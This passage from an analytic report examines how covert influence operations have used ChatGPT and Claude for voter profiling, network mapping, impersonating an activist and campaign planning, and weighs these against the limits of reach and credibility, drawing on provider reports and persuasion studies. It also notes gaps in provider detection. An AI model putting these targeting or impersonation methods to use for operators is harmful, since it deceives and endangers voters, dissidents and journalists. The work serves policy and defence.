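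None of the eight operations rose above Category Three. The operations that spread further mostly used models for tasks other than analysis and planning. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) puts two of them at the low end of Category Four because they got articles into Argentine and African news outlets. Both used ChatGPT mainly for writing and translation.

"Dark Clark", a Russian campaign in Latin America, is the only operation that OpenAI has placed in Category Five. It is one of two cases in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the campaign's operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops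 that used ChatGPT*, adds that they also used it to create fake leaked documents. The operators ran a front organisation whose human staff in Latin America did the research, apparently in good faith and without knowing that they worked for Russians.

Analysis may still be useful to an operator. Providers caught some of the eight operations early, and the Breakout Scale underrates narrow targeting.

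### Audience targeting

The Malaysian platform is the largest example of audience targeting in these reports. BBS used Claude to build a system that combined census results, election data and millions of voter records, and profiled voters in each constituency around the sensitive subjects of race, religion and royalty. The same platform ran about a thousand fake X accounts and a fake news site, and produced dossiers of invented allegations against an opposition politician and several civil society groups. BBS sold the targeting as part of a package, so a customer could have bought it together with the accounts and the material.

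Anthropic doesn't name a customer. BBS sought a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, apparently without success. Anthropic found no sign that the platform's material had spread among real communities, so there is no evidence yet that the profiling helped anyone win a vote.

The operation linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK) covered fewer people in more detail. Its operators collected data from over 500 social media channels and grouped people inside Iran by city, age, occupation, political views and arrest history, probably to tailor messages to them. They also impersonated a real activist in conversations with his contacts, then analysed about 52,000 archived messages to write psychological profiles of dozens of individuals.

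Anthropic established that at least four people in this campaign work for the official media of the MEK's political wing. It also saw a committee approving material, but couldn't confirm how far the movement's leaders controlled the work.

The operator linked to the United Arab Emirates had the smallest audience. Standing instructions described a campaign "to dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood globally". The operator used Claude to compile detailed personal files on 18 members of the European Parliament and prominent journalists, and also prepared dossiers on United Nations investigators who had criticised the UAE's conduct in Sudan. It ran about 300 fake influencer accounts. Some of the targeting lists were meant for senior Emirati officials. Anthropic couldn't confirm whether the officials received them, and it doesn't report that anyone approached a member of parliament as a result.

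A fifth case shows how similar audience targeting can be to surveillance. In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account whose operator was building a system to classify social media users in Iran and the Gulf. The operator gave Claude about 25 posts at a time and asked for each author's location, political leaning and demographic group (urban, clerical, military, youth, diaspora or rural), with a confidence rating for every answer. The results went into formal Arabic briefings that broke down opinion by Gulf nationality and recommended counter-narratives.

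A security service could use those briefings to watch critics, and a propagandist could use them to choose messages. The operator seems to have wanted more than briefings, because it also used the account to write posts for invented people on both sides of Iranian politics and had more than 255 synthetic accounts. Anthropic files the case under surveillance, so it isn't among the 26. Anthropic concluded that the operator was S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean company, or someone acting for it. The activity also closely matched a leaked S2T brochure that the journalism network Forbidden Stories had described in 2023. The system was still a pilot, and Anthropic found no evidence that anyone had used its later stages against real targets.

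#### The GoLaxy documents

In August 2025, researchers at Vanderbilt University revealed leaked documents about the Chinese company GoLaxy. The documents are useful because GoLaxy is an operator that doesn't depend on an American provider. According to The Salt Lake Tribune (2025), GoLaxy had profiled over 5,000 Taiwanese people's accounts. It had also mapped Taiwan's government institutions, recording each one's political tendencies, attitude to China and GPS coordinates.

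GoLaxy also kept profiles of at least 117 members of Congress (all Republicans, according to The Record), more than 2,000 American political figures and thought leaders, and thousands of right-wing influencers. The Record reports that the company collected huge amounts of social media data, built psychological profiles from it and used generative AI. The company's active operations seem to have stayed in the Indo-Pacific, so the American files may be preparation for a campaign, a sales demonstration or something else.

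GoLaxy denied the claims, and Axios couldn't verify the documents, which were not yet public. The Vanderbilt Institute of National Security's *The GoLaxy Documents* has since made an archive available. The evidence linking the company to the Chinese state is strong but incomplete. Defense One (2025) reports that a research institute affiliated with the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences founded GoLaxy in 2010, and that the documents indicate the company has worked with senior intelligence, party and military bodies. Nobody has publicly confirmed that the government directly controls it.

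### Networks and influencers

The clearest example of network mapping is another case that Anthropic classes as surveillance. An operator in China collected messages from over 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels, then used Claude to match identities across platforms, map networks and profile people connected with Uyghur armed units in Syria. Claude also scored people by how approachable they seemed. The operator was looking for informants and noted money troubles, separation from family and loss of faith in the cause.

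The same operator planned to use bot networks and mass complaints to platforms in an influence campaign against journalists in the Uyghur diaspora. This plan makes the case relevant to usage policies, even though the operator's main purpose was spying. Anthropic thinks, with low confidence, that the operator was a contractor for Chinese state security.

A group called Uncle Spam posted on both sides of American arguments about tariffs, sometimes as invented military veterans. OpenAI reports that the group repeatedly asked ChatGPT how to extract profiles and follower lists from X and Bluesky, and how to analyse profiles for personal characteristics and organisational ties. OpenAI doesn't know whether the group ever finished mapping anyone's network or used such a map to choose its audience.

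Some users have tried to use AI to identify critics and their backers. OpenAI's October 2025 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, describes one user, apparently linked to the Chinese government, who asked ChatGPT who was funding a critical X account. Another asked who had organised a petition in Mongolia. ChatGPT gave both users only public information, which didn't include the answers.

There is much less evidence of influencer ranking. None of the 26 cases clearly shows a model ranking people by how well they could spread a message. The closest is a likely Chinese operation that OpenAI calls "VAGue Focus", whose marketing material claimed that it used machine learning to find influential voices on social media. OpenAI couldn't verify the claim and doesn't report that ChatGPT did this work. The part of the operation that OpenAI could see consisted of nine X accounts and one website.

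Other operators looked for influential people without ranking them. Accounts that appeared to come from Russia asked ChatGPT for public information about German opposition activists and bloggers, including contact details, while producing posts about Germany's 2025 election. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a Chinese group that had ChatGPT write messages to a YouTuber, a former Chinese police officer living in America. The messages, written in the voices of invented Chinese immigrants, urged the YouTuber to speak about America's failings. The operators seem to have chosen the recipient themselves.

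The shortage of ranking cases has at least two possible explanations. Operators may not need a model for ranking, because follower counts are public and anyone who knows a country's politics can name its popular commentators. Or they may often ask for rankings without anyone noticing, because a request for the best-known fishing channels in a region doesn't look like part of an influence operation. The published cases don't show which explanation is right. Restricting this help would achieve little if operators don't need it, but if they often get it unnoticed, a provider that waits for signs of deception will miss many of these requests.

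### Campaign planning

Operators have used models for planning more often than for ranking or mapping. The three Iranian bodies went furthest, using Claude for campaign plans, operating manuals, systems of invented personas, schedules for amplifying posts, and databases of targets that named international officials and Iranian opposition figures. One of them, the Islamic Culture and Communications Organization, used Claude to help prepare a nine-part portfolio of international influence projects and plans for the Supreme Leader's funeral.

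The attribution is unusually strong for this kind of work. The operators hid their location with VPNs and foreign phone numbers, but told Claude their cities, employers and jobs. Their documents had institutional branding, and Anthropic checked several people's roles against public sources.

The operators planned a larger operation than Anthropic could observe. They wanted to work in 20 languages but had used six. One of the three bodies had a substantial distribution network, with paid campaigns on more than 100 channels. Those channels were on Iranian platforms, so much of its audience was probably domestic, although the plans were international.

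People linked to the Rybar network, whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers, used ChatGPT mostly to write and translate posts. One of them also asked for help with commercial proposals for covert campaigns in Africa. According to OpenAI, these included what appeared to be an election interference team, with local agents and large public events, and a campaign in Madagascar that might inflame protests. The most ambitious project had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. OpenAI found no activity on the ground that matched the proposals.

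It is hard to tell how much of the planning ChatGPT did. The user had it translate a list of services and edit a proposal, which is language work, and asked it about elections in Burundi and Cameroon, which is research a student might do. The user may have come up with all the campaign ideas.

The same doubt applies to the Chinese group that wrote to the YouTuber. Its operators, who probably worked for a private company with provincial governments as clients, had ChatGPT draft and polish a report on how to build influence on Facebook. The report covered groups, advertising, recommendations and ways to test which topics and audiences responded best. OpenAI describes this as AI supporting operational planning, but the operators had evidently studied Facebook at length, and ChatGPT may have done little more than improve the wording.

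In High Five, by contrast, the model's analysis fed directly into the propaganda. Comm&Sense had ChatGPT read social media posts about Philippine politics, especially those about President Marcos, and suggest themes for replies. It then asked for large numbers of short comments on each theme. It also had ChatGPT prepare statistics and sales pitches about the campaign, probably for its current client and possible new ones. A ban on planning would have stopped this operation when it asked for themes, and a ban on writing comments would have stopped it one step later. A rule against deception would have covered both steps.

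Two other groups wanted advice that ordinary marketers ask for. Uncle Spam asked when to post for the most engagement. It may have been trying to fix an old mistake, since Meta had noticed in 2022 that the group usually posted during Chinese office hours, when many Americans were asleep. Nine—emdash Line, which attacked the Philippine president and Hong Kong's democracy movement, asked for lists of niche and lightly regulated forums and for advice on starting a TikTok challenge. OpenAI likened the research requests to search engine queries and found that they produced similar results.

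Campaign planning also includes managing the people who carry out a plan. Operators in several countries ran a campaign defending Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina. One of them, who was in Pakistan and had links to a firm for hire, asked ChatGPT to help carry out instructions that set a daily quota of posts for each fake account and required progress reports. The Russian-run radio operation in the Central African Republic used Claude to score its staff. Both belong with the seven doubtful cases, because the operators had already decided whom to reach and what to tell them.

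### The limits of threat reports as evidence

The count of 15 out of 26 doesn't measure how many operators use models for analysis, because providers choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its cases are the "most notable and novel" it has found, rather than typical misuse. A system that profiles voters in 222 constituencies is more likely to be reported than a request for help with a mailing list. OpenAI's choices may also reflect its own interests, since its June 2026 report was about campaigns against American data centres and against OpenAI itself. The count also excludes Google, which publishes separate threat reports, and companies that publish none.

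Operations that used a model only for analysis may be missing from the reported cases because nobody caught them. OpenAI describes a "gray zone" of requests that could be innocent or abusive depending on their context, so it looks for patterns of behaviour instead of judging each request alone. Fake comments help it find those patterns because investigators can search social media for the exact words that ChatGPT produced. OpenAI used this method to trace Rybar's comments to accounts with no declared connection to the network. The method doesn't work for material that an operator keeps private, such as a list of voters on a laptop. Classification also matters, because Anthropic treats some of its most analytic cases as surveillance.

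Even when a provider finds an operation, it may see only part of the work. The commercial network in Anthropic's first threat report, published in 2025, belonged to an actor that OpenAI had already disrupted the year before under the name "A2Z". The Chinese user who wanted to plan the campaign against Japan's prime minister described colleagues using AI for monitoring and profiling, apparently with models such as DeepSeek and Qwen running on their own machines. If that is true, the operation used ChatGPT for paperwork and other models for analysis, so OpenAI's records alone would understate how much of its AI use was analysis.

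Much of the evidence also comes from operators describing themselves, often to someone they want to impress. BBS advertised its Malaysian platform as "military-grade", and its dashboards recorded engagement figures that Anthropic couldn't verify. Rybar's $600,000 figure comes from a sales proposal. Staff reporting to a superior have similar reasons to exaggerate.

Providers have misjudged operations by taking their apparent successes at face value. In 2024 OpenAI rated a Russian operation called "Stop News" at Category Three, largely because it seemed to have partnerships with British websites. The French agency VIGINUM and other researchers later showed that the partnerships were probably fictional and that the operators had exploited technical flaws to add material to the sites. OpenAI lowered the rating to Category Two.

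OpenAI found online activity that matched three things mentioned in the Chinese user's reports: a rare hashtag, a website that published dissidents' personal details and a fake obituary for a living activist. It could not prove or disprove many of the user's other claims, including that 300 people in one province worked on such operations. A provider's account of a request it saw is therefore much better evidence than the operator's account of what happened next.

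Evidence that operators used AI doesn't show how much it helped them. Anthropic said such work would otherwise need a staffed office, which suggests that the Iranian bodies saved considerable labour. OpenAI concluded that using ChatGPT for research gave Nine—emdash Line more convenience, "but not necessarily a greater capability". Neither company compared results with and without its model, which would be needed to measure the difference AI made. The closest available comparison is the campaign against Japan's prime minister, which apparently went ahead without ChatGPT's help and broadly followed the plan that ChatGPT had refused to work on.

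## What holds influence operations back

The campaign against Japan's prime minister had a plan, a hashtag and a set of memes, but almost nobody saw it. OpenAI found YouTube videos with single-digit views, and the campaign's most-viewed meme on Pixiv, a Japanese art site, had 108 views. The operators reported that platforms removed almost 200 of their accounts within days. ChatGPT had refused to help with the plan, but a better plan might not have achieved much more, because the operators had no audience.

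Withholding help with analysis and planning hinders operators only if they are short of what that help provides. An operation needs at least six inputs: content, accounts, reach (people who see the material), credibility, targeting and planning. For operations that post to the general public, reach and credibility seem scarcest. There is much less evidence about operations that approach a few people privately.

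### A model with invented numbers

Suppose the bottling company runs a secret campaign against the water treaty. For each input, the table shows how many voters a month the company could win over if it had unlimited amounts of the other five. All the numbers are invented.

| Input | Voters it could support each month |
|---|---|
| Content | 50,000 |
| Accounts | 20,000 |
| Planning | 3,000 |
| Targeting | 1,500 |
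| Credibility | 900 |
| Reach | 400 |

If no input can replace another, the campaign's effect equals the smallest number in the table, which is its reach of 400 voters. A model that writes ten times as much content raises the content figure to 500,000 but leaves the effect at 400, so it provides no uplift. Doubling the targeting figure also adds nothing. But if the company pays a popular fishing guide to attack the treaty, and this raises reach to 1,200, the effect rises to 900 and credibility becomes the limit. Better targeting would matter only if reach and credibility were both above 1,500.

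This is too strict, because good targeting can partly make up for a small audience. A different formula allows for that:

votes won = people reached × share open to the message × share of those who are convinced

If the company reaches 10,000 people, of whom 5% are open to the message, and 2% of those change their minds, it wins 10 votes. If a model helps it choose a different 10,000 people, of whom 20% are open to the message, it wins 40. Better targeting quadruples the effect but adds only 30 votes. A company that could reach a million people would gain 3,000 votes from the same improvement.

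Under either formula, extra content doesn't help an operator if nobody new sees it. Targeting adds nothing under the strict formula while reach is the limiting factor. Under the other formula, it always helps, but not much unless the operator already has an audience or needs only a few votes.

### Content and accounts

Operators produced a lot of content before they had AI. According to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, the Internet Research Agency had 400 people working on the 2016 American election and published almost 1,000 pieces a week at its height.

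A more recent example is the Social Design Agency (SDA), a Moscow company that works for the Kremlin. It helped run Doppelgänger, a campaign that cloned the websites of newspapers such as *Der Spiegel* and *The Washington Post* and planted false stories on them. In 2024 an anonymous source gave journalists about 3,000 of the agency's files. RFE/RL reports that in one of them, a video, the agency claimed to have made 39,899 pieces of content between January and April that year, including more than 30,000 posts and some 1,500 articles. That is about 2,300 pieces a week from a staff of just over 100.

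AI may have contributed little to this. Thomas Rid, a historian of disinformation, read the files and discussed them on a podcast, *Making Sense of the Doppelganger Disinformation Operation, with Thomas Rid* (Jurecic, Rid and Patja, 2024). He found only one mention of AI, a memo with instructions for staff to run memes through ChatGPT and Midjourney in the style of Monet, Gauguin and Kandinsky. Rid assumed the agency also used AI for some of its text.

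There is also reason for some scepticism about the agency's figures. VSquare, an investigative news site, reports a claim of 33.9 million comments in the same four months, or about 280,000 a day. Rid compared when staff posted comments with when they took screenshots of them, and concluded that people were doing this by hand. A hundred people can't post 280,000 comments a day by hand, so the agency must have automated most of them, counted something else or made the number up.

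The best measurement of what AI adds comes from DC Weekly, a fake American news site with ties to Russia. Around 20 September 2023, the site switched from copying other outlets' articles to rewriting them with an OpenAI model. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) collected 22,889 articles from before and after the switch. Daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level, and the range of topics widened.

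Wack and colleagues also showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, ten from each period. Both sets moved readers towards the articles' claims, with no significant difference between them, and readers found the site equally credible. AI therefore gave the operators more articles of about the same quality. The study didn't measure how many people visited the site, and its participants read the articles because the researchers asked them to.

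The stories from DC Weekly that spread furthest were a small part of its output. The site helped launder more than a dozen invented stories, mostly about Ukrainian corruption. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of Congress, repeated one claiming that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. Wack and colleagues think the other articles mainly served to make the site look genuine. If so, bulk content did help with credibility, though the operators had used copied articles for the same purpose before they used AI.

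Fake accounts are also cheap. Opening one usually requires a phone number that can receive a verification code, and vendors sell these codes openly. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* puts the average price of verifying an X account at $0.10, so verifying the thousand X accounts on the Malaysian election platform would have cost about $100. Some codes don't work. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large vendor and over 90% with another. Even with a 21% success rate, verifying a thousand X accounts would cost less than $500.

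Accounts on messaging apps cost more, averaging $0.89 for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp. Their prices also rose by 12% and 15% in the month before national elections, while Facebook and Instagram prices showed no such pattern. The researchers think this is because Telegram and WhatsApp accounts are tied to visible phone numbers, so an operator who wants to pass for a local needs a local number. But a price of about a dollar per account is unlikely to stop an operation that has funding.

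The vendors' codes don't provide followers or protect accounts from removal, though AI may help accounts avoid it. Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Propaganda*, studied people who make or counter propaganda in India and Taiwan, and found that AI was useful for evading detection by people and algorithms, and for working faster across languages and formats. An operation whose accounts last longer has more time to find an audience.

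### Seven posts from one prompt

Posts from the same source can reach very different numbers of people. A ChatGPT user linked to Rybar, the Russian media network, generated seven tweets with one prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. This is close to a *natural experiment*, in which one factor varies and the others stay roughly constant without a researcher arranging it.

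| | Views | Followers of the account |
|---|---|---|
| Most-seen tweet | over 150,000 | over 600,000 |
| Least-seen tweet | 57 | 827 |

The most-seen tweet had about 2,600 times as many views, and its account had about 725 times as many followers, so followers account for most of the gap. The remaining factor of three or four could be due to wording, timing, X's algorithm or chance. OpenAI also concluded that follower counts probably mattered more than the use of AI to write the tweets.

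Six tweets are a small sample, and their wording differed. OpenAI couldn't confirm how the tweets got from ChatGPT to the accounts, so it isn't clear whether the operators owned the large account, rented it or had a sympathetic contact. In any of these cases, the account was far more useful to them than the prompt.

Results were similarly uneven across a much larger set of posts. A Chinese unit reported making over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150, or three in a thousand, received more than 300 shares or comments.

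### Seventy websites and a radio station

Two of the operations Anthropic exposed in September 2026 show the same difference on a larger scale. LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency, used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages. Each site had its own X account, and more than 250 other fake accounts commented on the articles. Most of this drew little visible response from real people, and Anthropic rated the operation Category Two on the Breakout Scale.

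The Russian-run operation in the Central African Republic used Claude to write scripts for Radio Lengo Songo, a station in the capital, Bangui. According to the research project All Eyes On Wagner, the Russian mercenary company Wagner Group created and funded the station in 2017. The operators also got airtime on the national broadcaster in exchange for places on a Russian training programme for journalists. Anthropic rated this operation Category Four.

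The comparison is somewhat unfair because Anthropic closed LKM's account before its websites had time to build an audience, whereas the radio station had been broadcasting for years. The Breakout Scale also favours radio, because an operation reaches Category Four when mainstream media carry its material, regardless of audience size. Anthropic gives no audience figures for the station. Still, the Russian operators could use a station that already had a frequency, a staff and an established role in the community, while LKM had to attract every reader to its own pages.

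*Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), a report from Graphika, which investigates online networks, found a similar pattern in nine AI-assisted operations. AI had made the operations faster and larger, but the material was often crude, with broken text, stiff synthetic presenters and watermarked profile pictures. Public engagement figures suggest the operations still reached few genuine users.

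The evidence from DC Weekly and Rybar counts against the idea that these operations failed because their content was bad, which would make good content the scarce input. AI-written articles persuaded people who read them, and tweets from the same batch did very well or very badly depending on who posted them. But neither case involved the clumsy videos Graphika describes, and better models may already have fixed many of the faults it found in 2025.

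A large view count alone is weak evidence of an audience. Shadow Play, one of Graphika's cases, was a network of at least 30 YouTube channels praising China that collected 120 million views and 730,000 subscribers. However, some of its videos had no comments, and many of the comments on others probably came from fake accounts. Fake views are also cheap. The University of Cambridge cites a 2022 study in which about ten euros bought 90,000 fake views for a typical post, and at that rate 120 million would cost roughly €13,000. Graphika doesn't report that Shadow Play bought views.

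AI chatbots could make bulk content more valuable. Bloomberg News reviewed a newer set of leaked SDA files, dating from May 2023 to April 2026, which include plans for Wikipedia-style reference sites, media outlets and fake think tanks. The agency hoped to shape how both chatbots and people understand political issues. If a chatbot repeats a claim from such a site, the operator reaches the chatbot's users without having any followers. The files show plans, not results, but this is the most plausible way for bulk content to gain an audience.

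### Borrowed credibility

Operators often gain both reach and credibility by getting their material into outlets people already trust. In 2016 Russian military intelligence stole and leaked emails from Hillary Clinton's campaign chairman, and the American press covered them heavily. Rid points out in Jurecic and colleagues' podcast that those operators could prove their success by citing the coverage. The Internet Research Agency had only its engagement figures, which he considers unimpressive.

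A Russian operation in Africa did something similar with opinion articles written by ChatGPT. The largest of its own Facebook pages had only about 3,000 followers, but editors at several African news sites gave the articles readers and a reputable setting by publishing them. The articles ran under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a scholar with a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI searched Norwegian research records and found no sign of him.

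Doppelgänger's cloned newspapers copied the look of trusted outlets but didn't attract their readers. Rid calls the campaign's own amplification tiny and thinks its biggest boost came from anxious Western coverage of it. One SDA spreadsheet listed 163 press reports about the agency's work, and a promotional video for the Kremlin boasted of the agency's exposure. Pamment and Tsurtsumia (2025) studied the leaked files independently in *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger* and also concluded that people had overestimated the campaign's impact. They add that the agency used the countermeasures against it to strengthen its position.

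Some of its material may have spread further. According to RFE/RL, the agency claims credit in its records for a meme about Zelensky that Elon Musk shared and that users reshared 86,000 times. Rid warns that the agency claimed successes so carelessly that its claims prove nothing. Schemes' *Kremlin-Backed Disinformation Unit Tied To Zelenskyy Dubai Apartment Hoax* describes a false story about an apartment in Dubai, and one X account's post about it had about 1.5 million views. Both the meme and the story reached audiences that were not the agency's own.

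### Exposure in 2016

A large audience still doesn't guarantee an effect. By one common estimate, the Internet Research Agency's material reached 126 million Facebook users around the 2016 election. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency Foreign Influence Campaign on Twitter in the 2016 US Election* (2023), by Eady and colleagues, looked more closely at who saw such material on Twitter, linking Americans' answers in repeated surveys to the posts that could have appeared in their feeds.

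1% of the users accounted for 70% of the exposure to Russian accounts. Exposure was concentrated among people who identified strongly as Republicans, and users saw much more from American politicians and news media than from the Russian accounts. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting.

This could support either side of the argument about analytic help. The Russian posts competed with far more material from domestic sources, which suggests reach was the problem. But they went mostly to committed partisans, who were unlikely to change their vote, and better targeting might have reached more persuadable people. The study can't separate these explanations. It also covered only Twitter, so it doesn't measure the effect of the Facebook posts or the stolen emails.

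### An agency with plenty of analysts

The SDA is a useful test because its staff already did the analysis that a model might provide. Between 20 and 25 of them monitored the press, Telegram groups and social media in target countries, and Rid thinks they understood the divisive issues fairly well. In Germany, for example, the agency tried to blame Ukrainian refugees for high heating costs.

Its planners also divided audiences into groups. Re:Baltica's *Confrontation with Russia leads to poverty* describes plans to set Russian-speaking Latvians against Ukrainian refugees while persuading other Latvians that confronting Russia would make them poor. *'Engineering Human Souls'*, a newsletter article about leaked SDA documents, mentions instructions for inventing people to suit each country, such as a 38-year-old German woman worried about inflation.

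None of this gave the agency much of an audience. With a model, it might have needed fewer people for the monitoring, or divided Latvians into thirty groups instead of a few, but it would still have sent its messages through cloned websites and weak accounts.

The agency's planning had an obvious flaw. According to the same newsletter article, one document defined success in Germany as the far-right AfD reaching 20% in the polls. The AfD won 20.8% of the vote in February 2025, and the agency could count that as a success even if no German voter had seen its work. The agency could probably have found this flaw by asking a competent model. But it depended on the Kremlin for money, so it had good reason to prefer a target it might reach without doing anything.

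The agency could also buy reach directly. CheckFirst's *Influence by Design* (2025) found that the agency's ads on Meta's platforms drew over 123,000 clicks in the EU for about $338,000, or roughly $2.75 a click. Targeting does matter here, because if half the people who click have no interest in the message, the agency pays $5.50 for each interested person. A model that helped the agency avoid them would save it a lot of money. But Meta sells targeting along with its ads, so the model's uplift is only its improvement on Meta's own tools.

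### Paying people who already have an audience

Operators can also pay influencers for access to their audiences. This is a good test of whether choosing the right people is a real constraint. If operators with money can easily list whom to pay, something else must be limiting them.

In September 2024 American prosecutors charged two employees of RT, the Russian state broadcaster, with secretly funding American commentators. According to the indictment, the two had channelled nearly $10 million to a Tennessee company, which news organisations identified as Tenet Media. The company hired well-known right-wing commentators, some with more than a million YouTube subscribers. Prosecutors didn't charge the commentators, several of whom said they had been deceived about the source of the money. By the time of the indictment, Tenet had published nearly 2,000 videos, with over 16 million views on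 YouTube.

RT's employees hardly needed a model to find such well-known commentators. The difficult parts were paying them and hiding the source of the money, and the scheme used an invented European investor for this. It isn't clear what RT gained, since the commentators already had strong opinions and might have said much the same without the money.

Romania's 2024 presidential election is a more worrying and less clear case. Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate with little support in earlier polls, came first in the first round on 24 November with about 23% of the vote. Declassified Romanian intelligence documents described a coordinated TikTok campaign for him that included paid influencers. The Constitutional Court annulled the election on 6 December.

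In one part of the campaign, many influencers described the qualities of a good president without naming anyone, and comments under their videos promoted Georgescu. The Romanian news site Snoop later reported that the National Liberal Party, which supported a different candidate, had paid for these videos. It is therefore unclear who used them to help Georgescu, and nobody has separated their effect from that of TikTok's algorithm, his own videos or voters' anger at the established parties.

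The organisers in Romania could recruit influencers through an online marketplace where influencers sign up for paid promotions. Without it, choosing them would probably have been harder than choosing Tenet's commentators, because there were more of them and most were less famous. Such marketplaces already sort influencers by audience, so an operator who uses one has less need for a model to rank them.

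Neither case shows an operator who had money but didn't know whom to pay. But both involved large audiences, and follower counts are a poor guide to influence in a small community. The barbers and choir leader the blood-pressure charity wanted to find have no subscriber counts and aren't listed on any marketplace. A model could be more useful for finding people like them, if the operator had data on who talks to whom.

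### Which tasks relieve a real limit

*Audience targeting* does little for an operation that posts to the public and hopes for attention. The Malaysian platform's voter profiles didn't get its material into real communities, as far as Anthropic could see. Targeting becomes valuable when each contact costs money or when only a few people matter. Scams provide some evidence of this. A network in Cambodia aimed social media ads at Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining, and it was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month. OpenAI judged that whether a scam is distributed widely or targeted plays a significant part in its success. An influence operation against thirty legislative aides resembles the Cambodian scam more than it resembles Doppelgänger, because a handful of successes would be enough.

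*Influencer ranking* comes closest to supplying the scarcest input, since it helps an operator find people who already have reach and credibility. But the list is only useful if the operator can then pay, persuade or fool the people on it, and for national audiences it is easy to make without AI. AI ranking is most likely to help in small or unfamiliar communities, and for operators who can afford only a few influencers. Experiments on tailoring messages and on choosing whom to target first give a better idea of how large these gains might be.

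*Network mapping* could help an operator borrow credibility by showing whose word a target trusts. The MEK-linked operators who impersonated an activist show why that is valuable. They had Claude copy his style from about 8,400 of his Telegram posts and sent an invented news headline to more than 30 of his contacts at once. The contacts apparently didn't know the account was AI-assisted. The operators didn't need a map, because the activist's contacts already knew him. Someone without such an identity to steal would need to work out whom to impersonate or befriend. Cases where this limit matters leave the least public evidence, so nobody knows how common they are.

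*Campaign planning* seems to be the least scarce of the four. The SDA had plans for several countries, and the Kenyan operator who asked Claude for tweets in batches of fifty had already chosen the topics, talking points and hashtags. A small operator might still save money by using a model instead of a planner, and could spend it on something scarcer. If the planner would have cost $30,000, for example, the operator could buy about 11,000 more clicks at the price the SDA paid.

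## How much targeting and influencer selection add

Restricting analysis hinders an operator only if the analysis would make the campaign more effective. Many studies of audiences of thousands have found that tailoring a message to its reader usually adds little to a good general message, while choosing the right people to contact can add more. Very little evidence exists for campaigns aimed at a few named people, but there are reasons to expect analysis to help more in those cases.

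### Tailoring the message

Audience targeting involves deciding whom to approach and what to tell each of them. Most experiments on *microtargeting* (fitting political messages to individuals or small groups) test only the choice of message.

*Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting* (2023), by Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues, reported one of the larger gains from targeting. According to MIT News, the researchers first tested video ads about an immigration bill and universal basic income on more than 23,000 people, then used the results to train a statistical model to pick an ad for each viewer. More than 5,000 new participants were each shown either the model's choice, the ad that had done best overall, a random ad or no ad. Targeting by one trait, such as party, could be 70% more effective than showing everyone the best ad. Using up to four traits brought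 no further gain, and the benefit of targeting varied a lot between the two policies.

Language models have done worse at tailoring messages. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, had GPT-4 write 200-word messages on four issues for a sample of 8,587 people. Some messages used up to nine facts about the reader, such as age, education and party. On average, messages tailored to accurate facts about the reader moved opinion by 4.83 percentage points, messages tailored to inaccurate ones by 3.12, and general messages written without any such facts by 6.20. The average differences between the accurately tailored messages and the other two kinds were small enough to be due to chance. On sanctions against China, however, the general message moved opinion by 11.94 points, clearly more than the 7.29 points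 for the tailored messages.

An experiment by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, seemed to suggest the opposite. They had 900 people debate either GPT-4 or another person for about ten minutes. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, job status and politics. The odds that participants moved towards their opponent's side were 81.2% higher when they debated GPT-4 with this information than when they debated a person without it.

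That figure combines the advantage of being GPT-4 with that of having the data. GPT-4 without the data raised the odds by 21.9%, so the data account for a factor of 1.812 / 1.219, or about 1.49. The original paper called this difference significant, but in September 2026 Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues reported in *Author Correction* that they had miscalculated. The 95% confidence interval for the gain from personal data runs from −2.9% to +127.6%, so the data may have done nothing or may have more than doubled the odds. With only 150 debates for each kind of opponent, the experiment was too small to tell.

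*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) wrongly presents the 81.2% as the gain over a persuader without personal data, and cites it as a reason for collecting participants' profiles to personalise its texts.

The largest experiments are less affected by chance. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. They tested three ways of personalising the conversations: adding a participant's own explanation of their views to the model's instructions, training the model on conversations with personal data, and using personal data to choose among possible replies. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, and never more than one point with any method. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence added 2.29 points,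 over five times as much, and required no knowledge of the audience.

| Experiment | Tailored message compared with | Difference tailoring made |
|---|---|---|
| Tappin and colleagues | Best single ad | Effect up to 70% larger |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | General message by GPT-4 | 1.37 points lower, possibly chance |
| Salvi and colleagues | GPT-4 without personal data | Odds 48.7% higher, possibly chance |
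| Hackenburg and colleagues | The same kind of conversation without personalisation | 0.43 points higher |

Results from smaller studies are also mixed. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that AI messages moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 points, with no clear advantage for customised ones. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) tested charity appeals on people who could give away part of a ten-cent bonus. Tailoring helped in one of its two experiments. In the other, appeals tailored to the wrong sort of person did worse, and there was no other effect.

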